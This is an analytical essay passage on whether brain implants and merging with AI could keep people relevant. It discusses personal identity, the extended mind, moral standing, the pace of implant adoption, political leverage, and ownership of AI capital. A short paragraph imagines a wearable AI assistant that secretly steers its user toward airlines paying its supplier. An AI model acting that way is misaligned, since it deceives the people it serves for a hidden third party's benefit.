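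Survival matters to anyone considering an operation, because staying employable is pointless if the procedure ends their life. Values matter to more people, because people want influence so that the world reflects what they care about. Moral standing matters most to unaugmented people, who would need augmented people to keep treating them as equals.

### What it takes to be the same person

Two things can be exactly alike without being the same thing. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives the example of two identical white billiard balls. If one is painted red, it looks different but is still the same ball. Similarly, someone whose character changes after an accident is usually still the same person, though on some views a large enough change would leave a different person.

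Parfit imagines a machine that destroys his body while recording the state of every cell, and another machine that builds an exact copy on Mars. The copy remembers his life and believes it is him. It is unclear whether he has travelled or died. In a second version, the machine leaves the original alive but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. He can talk to the copy by video, and the copy feels nothing when he pinches himself, so they seem to be two people.

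On the brain-based view, a person survives only if enough of their brain does, so the traveller dies in both versions. On the psychological view, survival depends on memories, intentions and character, which the copy shares. Most forms of this view also require that there be only one such successor.

Parfit concluded that people should care about a combination of psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever causes them, rather than survival in the strict sense (summarised in Steuwer 2020, *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*). Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier plan. Continuity is an overlapping chain of such links. Parfit (1973) pointed out that connectedness comes in degrees.

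Augmentation could leave a person with little in common with the one who chose the operation, even if the chain of psychological links between them never broke. If 90% of a person's links survive each year, about 35% remain after ten years. If augmentation reduced the yearly figure to 70%, only about 3% would remain.

Philosophers remain divided on personal identity. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17% a biological one. When asked about a teletransporter like Parfit's, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death.

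### Replacing the brain piece by piece

The philosopher Susan Schneider doesn't know whether Musk and many others who promote merging with AI have considered this dispute, though she credits Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with addressing it. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, describes two dangers. If microchips can't support consciousness, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for it would leave a body that acted like the person but experienced nothing. Even if chips can support consciousness, too many changes might turn the person into someone else.

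Many advocates assume that a person is a pattern, like a program that could run on any hardware. Schneider objects that a scan could give a second being the same pattern, and the two couldn't both be the original person. She suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. This is a good argument against the claim that a person survives by being copied, but a much weaker one against replacing neurons one at a time inside the skull, which leaves one person on one continuous path.

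Chalmers argues that a person could survive the gradual replacement of their brain. In his example, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did, until no biological brain remains after 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him. If Dave is the same person after each operation as before it, he is the same person at the end.

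Arguments like this can mislead, since removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, but removing enough of them does. One could similarly argue that Dave survives less and less as the months pass. Chalmers replies that the body already replaces the matter in everyone's brain over the years, and few people think this is gradually killing them. He is reasonably confident that Dave survives, but much less sure that a person would survive if their brain were destroyed and a copy run instead.

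Dave's circuits only duplicate the old tissue, whereas augmentation is meant to do something new. In a brief, separate discussion of enhancement, Chalmers says it is reasonable to believe that a person survives an overhaul if it happens one component at a time and each stage is psychologically continuous with the one before. Even so, a person could change a great deal over many stages, as the figures above show.

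*Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes a way to test whether chips can support consciousness. Doctors would replace a small part of a patient's brain with a chip and ask whether any experience had disappeared. A reported loss would be evidence that this kind of chip can't support consciousness, but the absence of one would be weaker evidence that it can. A chip that perfectly duplicated the tissue's function would produce the same reports whether or not the experience remained. Chalmers thinks it implausible that people could be so wrong about their own experience, but he bases this on argument rather than measurement.

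If chips turned out to be unable to support consciousness, augmented people would face a limit that AI does not. Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* calls consciousness a possible "design ceiling" on human augmentation. People could add machines around the conscious parts of the brain, but couldn't safely replace those parts with faster chips.

Turner and Schneider don't claim to know which theory of survival is right. They want regulators to make companies explain the dispute to customers, much as genetic counsellors explain a test before a patient takes it. They also provisionally advise people to prefer biological enhancement to replacing brain tissue with chips. Today's implants leave nearly all the tissue in place, so the danger that the original person won't survive hardly applies to them.

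### When a tool becomes part of a mind

A device might become part of a person without replacing any of the brain. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count outside it. Tetris players can rotate a falling shape in their heads, which takes about a second, or on screen by pressing a button, which takes about 0.3 seconds. If an implant rotated the shape, most people would call that part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

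Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. Four features of the case support this:

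1. Otto always has the notebook and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last condition is necessary. In 1998 they thought the internet would usually fail several of the conditions, unless someone was unusually reliant on computers and trusting. An AI assistant that a person wears all day and obeys without thinking comes much closer to meeting them.

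Suppose the assistant secretly favours airlines that pay its supplier. It could still meet the first three conditions, because they concern how the user treats the tool, not whose interests it serves. It would fail the fourth, because the user had not already accepted the biased advice. If the fourth condition isn't necessary, advice planted by the supplier could count as the user's own belief. A tool could therefore be part of a person's mind while serving someone else's interests.

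An assistant with its own aims is also more like an accountant or close collaborator than a notebook. Clark and Chalmers consider the case where such a person holds some of someone else's beliefs, which they say requires a high degree of trust, reliance and easy access. But an accountant who secretly earns commissions has his own purposes, however much his client trusts him, and so does the assistant, even if its records are part of the user's mind.

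### From a memory aid to 1% of the thinking

The views are easier to compare using a hypothetical case. Ana, a doctor, starts with glasses that remind her of patients' histories. Later she gets an implant that suggests diagnoses, and then one that chooses treatments. Eventually her brain does only 1% of the thinking. That could happen because her brain is still healthy but an AI does 99 times as much thinking, or because surgeons have replaced nearly all of her brain.

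| Stage | Brain-based view | Psychological view | Extended mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory aid | Ana survives | Ana survives, perhaps remembering more of her past | The records are part of her memory if she relies on them as Otto does |
| Implant that suggests | Ana survives | Ana survives | Suggestions she weighs remain outside her mind |
| Implant that decides | Ana survives | The link to her past weakens if the decisions change her aims | Choices she accepts automatically may count as hers |
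| 1% of the thinking, brain intact | Ana survives | Ana survives if her memories and aims continue | Much of her mind may lie outside her brain |
| 1% of the thinking, brain mostly replaced | Ana probably dies | Ana survives if the new parts preserve her memories and aims | The new parts may belong to her mind, but this doesn't settle whether she survived |

Even the memory aid may be a problem if, as one version of the psychological view holds, people must also make sense of their lives as a story. Turner and Schneider discuss wearable cameras whose software arranges pictures into a life story. These could help someone remember the past, but the software might also replace the person's own account with a generated one.

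At the next stages, accepting the implant's output without checking it helps make the implant part of Ana's mind, but she loses the chance to catch its mistakes. If she checks each suggestion, the implant remains more like an adviser. A closer merger in this sense could therefore leave her with less control.

If an augmented person's brain does only 1% of her thinking, whether she has survived depends on how she reached that point. If she still has her whole brain, she survives on the brain-based view, however large the attached AI becomes. If surgeons replaced most of her brain, she probably doesn't, although someone might argue that she does by comparing her to Parfit's wooden ship, which remains the same ship after fifty years of repairs have replaced every plank.

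Heavy augmentation affects what a person can consent to. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, assumes that a person's own brain must do any processing that makes consent valid. On that assumption, adding machine power can't increase a person's capacity to consent without limit, because the brain still has to handle what passes between it and the machine. If an implant made 1,000 decisions a day and its user could properly consider 50, she could consent individually to only 5% of them. She could approve a general policy for the rest, as patients do before surgery, but she would need to understand what it allowed.

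As a solution, Kitamura proposes adding brain tissue grown from stem cells, though the model assumes that larger additions carry a greater risk to identity. It assumes no such risk from machines, which is almost the reverse of Schneider's concern. The paper reports no experiments, so its conclusions depend on these assumptions.

### Keeping what people care about

One objection to radical enhancement is that people could survive it and still lose what made life worth living, including the relationships and activities they wanted to protect. If Ana thought 100 times faster, a ten-second pause in conversation would feel like about 17 minutes. She might remember loving her husband but find talking to him unbearable, and she might stop enjoying chess with her daughter because every game had become trivial.

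Some critics value human limits themselves. Turner and Schneider describe one such view, that vulnerability helps preserve traits such as humility. Transhumanists, a group in which Turner and Schneider include Bostrom, want technology to expand human abilities radically. They reply that enhancement should be optional and should help people flourish. They expect future people to have much longer lives, greater intelligence and even deep friendships with AI.

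People also change profoundly without technology, and their new values can be better than their old ones. Adults rarely want the toys they loved at five, and nobody thinks growing up was a mistake for that reason. Hyperdimensional compares AI to writing, which changed how people think by making long chains of reasoning possible. Literate people are no less human because of that change.

These comparisons show that change isn't necessarily a loss, but not that every change is acceptable. A child who grows up can usually keep relationships with people who are changing too, and a reader can argue with a book. But an implant might directly change what Ana wants, without giving her any reason she could examine. If she later said she was glad, that would be weak evidence that she had chosen well, because the implant might have made her glad. Reversible trials would help, especially if she wrote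 down beforehand what would count as a bad result and let someone she trusted decide whether to stop.

Whether augmentation keeps people relevant depends partly on where their new values come from. If augmented people keep power but an AI's training or a supplier's commercial interests have shaped what they want, their power no longer serves human wishes as advocates intended. Ordinary cultural change also alters what people want, but people can argue about it and resist it as it happens.

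### Whether enhanced people could outrank others

People often justify giving humans higher moral standing than other animals by pointing to abilities such as reasoning and planning. If greater ability always meant higher standing, radically enhanced people might outrank everyone else. If an enhanced patient and an unenhanced patient needed the same donor heart equally, a hospital might then have to give it to the enhanced one.

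On one view, moral standing depends on a threshold. Anyone who can understand reasons and take responsibility has full standing, and greater ability adds nothing, so a brilliant mathematician has no greater right to life than her neighbour. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if the highest possible threshold lay just below ordinary human ability, and enhanced people might claim to have crossed a higher one. A threshold based on reasoning also fails to explain why babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities should have full standing.

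Another answer bases moral standing on having experiences and a life that can go well or badly. This protects people whatever their intelligence, though it also implies that many animals deserve more protection than they now get. A more cautious answer is that some possible being might have higher standing, but no foreseeable enhancement would create one. This seems right for the gains now on offer. People with IQs of 85 and 145 already have equal rights, and the 60-point gap between them is more than eight times the average gain that Nucleus claims for embryo selection.

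Augmented people could also lose standing, because others might refuse to believe that someone with a partly artificial brain was conscious. Chalmers expects this doubt to fade once people have friends and relatives with such brains, and to seem as offensive as doubting the consciousness of another ethnic group. Whether augmented people gain or lose standing, the danger is that a powerful group could act on a belief in its own superiority long before philosophers had settled whether it was true.

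### Whether the pair is in effect an AI

Shulman claims that a human-AI pair would soon be an AI system in effect. One way to test this is to remove each part and see how much performance falls. Clark and Chalmers note that removing a closely coupled tool lowers a person's performance, just as removing part of the brain would. If removing the person barely lowered the pair's performance, that would support Shulman's claim.

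Suppose Ana completes ten tasks a day alone and 1,000 with her AI. If the AI alone would complete 600, the other 400 depend on her, even though her brain does only 1% of the thinking. If the AI alone would complete all 1,000, she adds nothing to the pair's output, and an employer would be right to regard the pair as an AI system with a person attached.

Someone who does a small share of the thinking can still have a large influence. Hyperdimensional predicts that everyone will eventually be like the chief executive of a vast organisation of AI workers. The head of a company with 1,000 employees does perhaps a thousandth of its thinking but may decide what everyone works on. This comparison supports human relevance only while the person actually directs the work and the company would do worse without them.

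Shulman's argument depends on AI continuing to improve, which would raise the number of tasks it could complete without Ana from 600 towards 1,000. As that number approached 1,000, high output from augmented workers would no longer show that people had stayed relevant. A country could report that "augmented citizens" produced everything it made, even if their AI systems would have produced just as much without them.

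Advocates can answer that what matters is whose interests the person and the AI together serve. *We have to Upgrade* expresses the hope that people might become "something like the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex". The amygdala is involved in emotion, so this resembles Urban's picture of AI as a new layer that serves the older parts of the brain. Similarly, a young heir may live very well on a fortune that her trustees manage, even though she contributes nothing to its growth.

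The heir benefits from the fund, but nobody needs her to run it. She depends on honest trustees and on courts to enforce her rights. If people keep their influence only while others need them, her position is insecure, and so is that of an augmented person whose AI could work just as well alone. Law and ownership may be enough to protect her, but then the same rules could require an AI to serve someone with no implant.

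## Who would be augmented, and who would hold political power

Augmentation could keep a few people useful alongside AI without helping anyone else. A government can ignore one unhappy worker, but it can't ignore the millions who pay its taxes and run its services, because they might stop. If only a small group stayed useful, that group might keep its influence while everyone else lost theirs. Most people would keep their influence this way only if augmentation reached most people.

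### Why numbers give people leverage

The Intelligence Curse, an online essay series about AI replacing human labour, gives two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people. People generate taxes and profits, and they can remove those in power by voting or revolting. Both kinds of leverage depend on large numbers of people, since a state can imprison one person who refuses to pay tax but not half the population.

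Kulveit and colleagues trace some political rights to states' dependence on their citizens. They cite Tilly (1990), who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. A state that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even tax collection depends on most people paying without being forced.

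A ruler can buy the support of a small group much more cheaply than that of a large one. Suppose a government has annual revenue of $500 billion, and AI systems and 250,000 augmented workers produce almost everything in the country. Paying each of those workers $100,000 a year to stay loyal would cost $25 billion, or 5% of revenue. Paying the same to 25 million workers would cost $2.5 trillion, five times the revenue. A government that needs 25 million people therefore has to offer benefits they can share, such as fair courts and a vote, which also protect people it doesn't need.

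The 250,000 augmented workers could bring the economy to a halt by striking, but a strike by everyone else would barely affect it. The augmented workers might use their power to help others, since many would have friends and relatives without implants. But everyone else would then depend on their goodwill.

The Intelligence Curse is more hopeful. It argues that if even a small fraction of people stay economically relevant, states and companies will still invest in people to develop exceptional talent. This is plausible if nobody can tell which children will become exceptional, because the state then has to educate all of them. But if augmentation supplies most of the ability, the argument is less plausible, because the state could augment only a chosen few. A state can also invest in training talented people without giving anyone a vote.

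### How long it would take to reach 1% of humanity

Neuralink aims to implant its devices in 20,000 people a year by 2031, according to investor documents described in Reuters' *Neuralink targets $1 billion revenue by 2031, Bloomberg News reports* (2025). At that rate, giving implants to one percent of humanity, or about 80 million people, would take 4,000 years.

In practice Neuralink would never reach 80 million users at that rate, because implants wear out:

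people with a working implant = operations per year × years each implant lasts

If each implant lasted ten years, the number of users would level off at 200,000, or 0.0025% of humanity. Every operation after that would replace an old device. The table compares this with other rates.

| Rate | Operations per year | Years to carry out 80 million operations | Most people with a working implant, if each lasts ten years |
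|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink so far | about 12 | 6.7 million | 120 |
| Deep brain stimulation, average since 1997 | about 8,400 | 9,500 | 84,000 |
| Neuralink's target for 2031 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| China's forecast BCI market in 2040, spent entirely on implants | 340,000 | 235 | 3.4 million |
| Rate needed to keep 1% of humanity supplied | 8 million | 10 | 80 million |

The Chinese figure is a rough calculation. ECNS, a Chinese state news site, reports that the country's BCI market may exceed 120 billion yuan, or about $17 billion, by 2040. Neuralink's targets of $1 billion in revenue and 20,000 operations imply a price of about $50,000 per operation. At that price, $17 billion would pay for 340,000 operations. Some of the money would go on headsets, which would lower the number, but Chinese implants might be cheaper, which would raise it. At the same $50,000 price, 8 million operations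 a year would cost $400 billion.

Neuralink plans five large clinics, so each would have to treat about 4,000 people a year, or 16 every working day. Robots could speed up the surgery, and Medical Design & Development's *Musk Says Neuralink Will Begin ‘High-Volume’ Production of Brain Implants* reports that the company is moving towards an almost entirely automated procedure. Even so, keeping 1% of humanity supplied would take 2,000 clinics that busy. Neuralink has also missed much smaller targets. Musk planned 20 to 30 more implants in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), but by November 2026 the company had given implants to only a little over 30 people in total.

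The result depends heavily on how fast the number of operations grows. If it doubled every two years after 2031, the total would pass 80 million in 2052, not counting replacements. By then, clinics would be carrying out about 29 million operations a year. Deep brain stimulation, which has spread slowly, is a closer comparison than mobile phones. Phones became common within a few decades, but a shop can sell one in minutes, and the buyer doesn't need a surgeon or years of follow-up.

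Most of the first users would also be patients. The three products in Neuralink's plan are for communication, blindness, and tremor or Parkinson's disease. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reports that the company hopes to put an implant in a healthy person by 2030. Even if it succeeds, a product that office workers can buy would still be a long way off.

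Devices that need no surgery could spread much faster than implants, which is why The Intelligence Curse recommends them. If companies sold 20 million headsets a year, 80 million people could have one after four years. Drugs have already passed the 1% mark in the United States, where about 2% of adults use prescription stimulants non-medically each year. But drugs produce small gains at best, and headsets record much weaker signals than implants. So the forms of augmentation that could reach most people soon are the least likely to keep them employable.

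### Whether augmentation would create an elite

If augmentation is expensive, rich people will probably get it first. It could raise their earnings, which would help them pay for the next upgrade. Genetic enhancement could make the divide partly biological, because children would inherit some of the advantage. Today a rich family can buy good schools but can't ensure that its children are talented, and a gifted child from a poor family can sometimes overtake those children. Embryo selection would improve the rich family's odds, though even the gain of about 7 IQ points that Nucleus claims would leave a lot to chance.

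Some advantages are valuable only while other people lack them. A small gain from a drug might help someone beat an otherwise similar rival to a job, but not if the rival took the drug too. Both would then pay for it and risk its side effects, and neither would be more likely to get the job. The employer might still gain from slightly better work.

Defenders of enhancement can reply that many improvements also benefit people who don't have them. A scientist with a better memory might find a cure that saves thousands of strangers. Some abilities, such as literacy, become more useful as they spread, because a literate person can write to more people. Prices tend to fall, and governments can pay for those who can't afford a treatment. Some drugs seem to help people with lower scores the most, so giving them to everyone might narrow the gap slightly.

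These replies are reasonable for drugs and cheap devices but weaker for implants, because surgery and years of follow-up may not get cheaper as quickly as electronics do. Equal access might not bring equal benefits either. Erler and Müller note that differences in brain activity may make BCIs harder for some people to use, and training might not fix this.

Even a temporary lead could matter politically. If augmentation took twenty years to become affordable, the first users could spend those years gaining control of companies and changing laws in their favour. The Intelligence Curse supports augmentation but acknowledges that it might increase inequality and concentrate power, so it calls for more redistribution.

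For now, though, AI ownership seems more likely than augmentation to create an elite. Implants have so far gone to patients. The Intelligence Curse predicts that AI companies will collect payments from the whole economy if their systems can do most work. The companies' owners would not need implants to become extremely powerful, and they might be able to replace augmented engineers like any other employees.

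### Pressure to accept augmentation

People may come under pressure to accept augmentation they would rather avoid. MacInnes and colleagues (2024), cited by Kulveit and colleagues, argue that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". If augmented soldiers or engineers gave one country a clear advantage, its rivals would find it hard to refuse the same technology. No country has such an advantage yet, but governments may invest early for fear that another will gain one first.

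China has made BCIs one of six priority future industries in its 15th Five-Year Plan, according to ECNS. The Shanghai company NeuroXess launched a project in January 2026 to build a large implant factory in Nanchang. StairMed, also based in Shanghai, has raised money from the technology firms Tencent and Alibaba. The plan shows that China wants a strong BCI industry, but it isn't evidence that China intends to augment healthy workers.

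Soldiers may find augmentation especially hard to refuse because they have to obey orders. Erler and Müller report that the American and Chinese militaries are considering BCIs for silent communication and faster decisions. A more speculative use is to control pain and fear during combat.

Devices that control fear could weaken an important limit on governments. A ruler who orders the army to fire on protesters has to worry that the soldiers will refuse, perhaps because they fear what will happen to them afterwards. Suppressing that fear might make them more obedient. The army would still need its soldiers, but they would have less influence over how the government used them, because being useful gives people leverage only if they can refuse to cooperate.

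The philosophers Erler and Müller think civilian workers are unlikely to face pressure to have brain surgery for the foreseeable future. Employers are more likely to require headsets that monitor attention. Erler and Müller suggest that requiring headsets may be no worse in principle than requiring training, though they accept that it could violate workers' privacy or their freedom to let their minds wander. The comparison seems too generous, because a training course ends and doesn't leave the employer with recordings of workers' brain activity.

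Even if employers don't require augmentation, a worker who sees augmented colleagues win every promotion may feel unable to refuse it. Once most colleagues have the device, those without it may lose their jobs. The Intelligence Curse concedes that governments might use BCIs to read people's minds, and perhaps eventually to control them. It expects privacy technology and good laws to make the devices beneficial overall, but that outcome depends on the same institutions that AI may weaken.

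### Whether people can keep rights without being needed

People may keep their influence even if their work isn't needed. Pensioners in democracies have votes and legal rights although most no longer work. Children produce almost nothing, yet the law protects them and the state pays for their schools. If everyone else could have such rights and protections without working, augmentation would be unnecessary.

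But pensioners and children are closely connected to people others do need. Most workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, so they have reasons to defend pensions. Children have parents who vote, and governments expect the children to become taxpayers. A better test would be a country whose government could do without almost all of its adults' work, but no such country exists.

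Oil states come closest, and their records vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, according to Eibl and Hertog (2023), quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the Omani figures.

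Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers who feared an uprising built welfare states to prevent one, so people could win benefits even when the government didn't need their taxes. The Intelligence Curse argues that this probably wouldn't work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect a revolt early and stop it with drones. A ruler could also withdraw the benefits once the danger had passed. This leverage also depends on how many people could revolt, which would matter less if the government had cheap autonomous weapons.

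Norway is a more hopeful example. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil but remains a democracy, and it has saved more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, in a national fund. It had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. The Intelligence Curse cites Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Strong institutions can evidently survive a large income that doesn't come from workers. But Norway, like other oil states, still needs its people, so it doesn't show what would happen if it needed none of them.

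Kulveit and colleagues expect citizens' rights to erode when governments no longer depend on citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians could rely on AI to recommend policies, draft laws and interpret existing laws. Citizens would find it harder to understand or challenge those policies and laws. A government that restricted protest or voting would also risk less, because it wouldn't lose much tax revenue or many useful workers.

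Defenders of legal rights can answer that the law already protects people who could never defend themselves. Any one person is much weaker than the rest of society combined, but their neighbours don't usually take their house, partly because the neighbours rely on the same property laws. Powerful people in an AI economy might keep those laws for the same reason. But many past societies protected some people's property while denying others the right to own any, so the powerful could keep property rights only for themselves.

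Rights would probably last longer than the simplest version of the disempowerment argument implies, because somebody has to want to remove them and succeed. But nobody knows how much longer. One warning sign would be a change in where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If taxes on AI companies pushed that share towards the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, governments would have much less reason to worry about workers.

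### Ownership and legal limits as alternatives

People could also keep influence by owning the companies, chips and land that an AI economy uses. Millidge doubts in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that this would work by default, even if people owned everything at the start. He draws a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, when wealthy landowning aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs. A commenter on the piece objects that the aristocracy wasn't a single class with one interest to defend. That helps explain why aristocrats didn't act together to stop the change, but humanity is even larger and more divided.

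Suppose people own 99% of all capital and reinvest enough for it to grow 5% a year, while AI systems own the other 1% and theirs grows 15% a year. After about 50 years each side would own half, although people would be more than 11 times as rich as before. After a century people would own only about 1%. They might still live very well, but they would have little say in what the economy produced.

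The Intelligence Curse therefore proposes that governments ban AI systems from owning assets or shares and from serving as company directors or senior executives. This would prevent the outcome in the example, but a few people could still end up owning nearly everything if their investments grew faster than everyone else's. A company could also appoint a human director who approved whatever its AI recommended, so the ban would have to cover who makes the decisions as well as who formally holds the position.

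A national fund that owned shares in highly automated companies and paid every citizen a dividend would spread ownership more widely. With a 3% annual payout, Norway's fund could give each citizen about $9,000 a year. Norway built its fund from decades of oil revenue, and most countries have nothing similar to start from. The paper on token taxes proposes taxing AI use to raise money, and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reasons to serve citizens.

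| | Augmentation | Broad ownership | Legal limits on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could benefit | People who can get an effective device or treatment | Every citizen, if the law gives them a share | Everyone in countries that enforce the limits |
| When it could start | Drugs now, implants for healthy workers probably after 2030 | When governments pass the laws and find the money | When governments pass the laws |
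| Whether others still need people | Yes, while they improve on AI working alone | No | Yes, for work or decisions reserved for people |
| Main weakness | AI may improve faster | A government could take the shares or dividends away | Companies and rival states gain by evading the limits |

The Intelligence Curse also proposes giving each person an AI agent that follows their judgement and earns money for them. The government would tax the person's income instead of the agent's activities, so it would still depend on citizens for revenue. This would work best if the person's judgement made the agent more productive. If it didn't, the government could collect the same amount by taxing the agents directly, and only the law would preserve the owner's role.

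Kulveit and colleagues expect legal limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind one that doesn't. International agreements would help, but only if countries could check that others were complying. Broad ownership avoids some of this problem because it lets companies use AI freely and gives citizens part of the profits.

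Augmentation could support these measures by keeping people useful while politicians pass them. The Intelligence Curse warns that AI might replace most workers within a single election cycle. If AI's abilities double every four to seven months, delaying that replacement by four years would require augmentation to make people about 120 to 4,100 times as effective. If each doubling made AI only 20% more useful to employers, making people about 3.5 to 9 times as effective would be enough. No drug or device has come close to making healthy people even 3.5 times as effective. Governments could instead begin passing ownership laws and limits on AI now, while they still need most adults to work and pay taxes.
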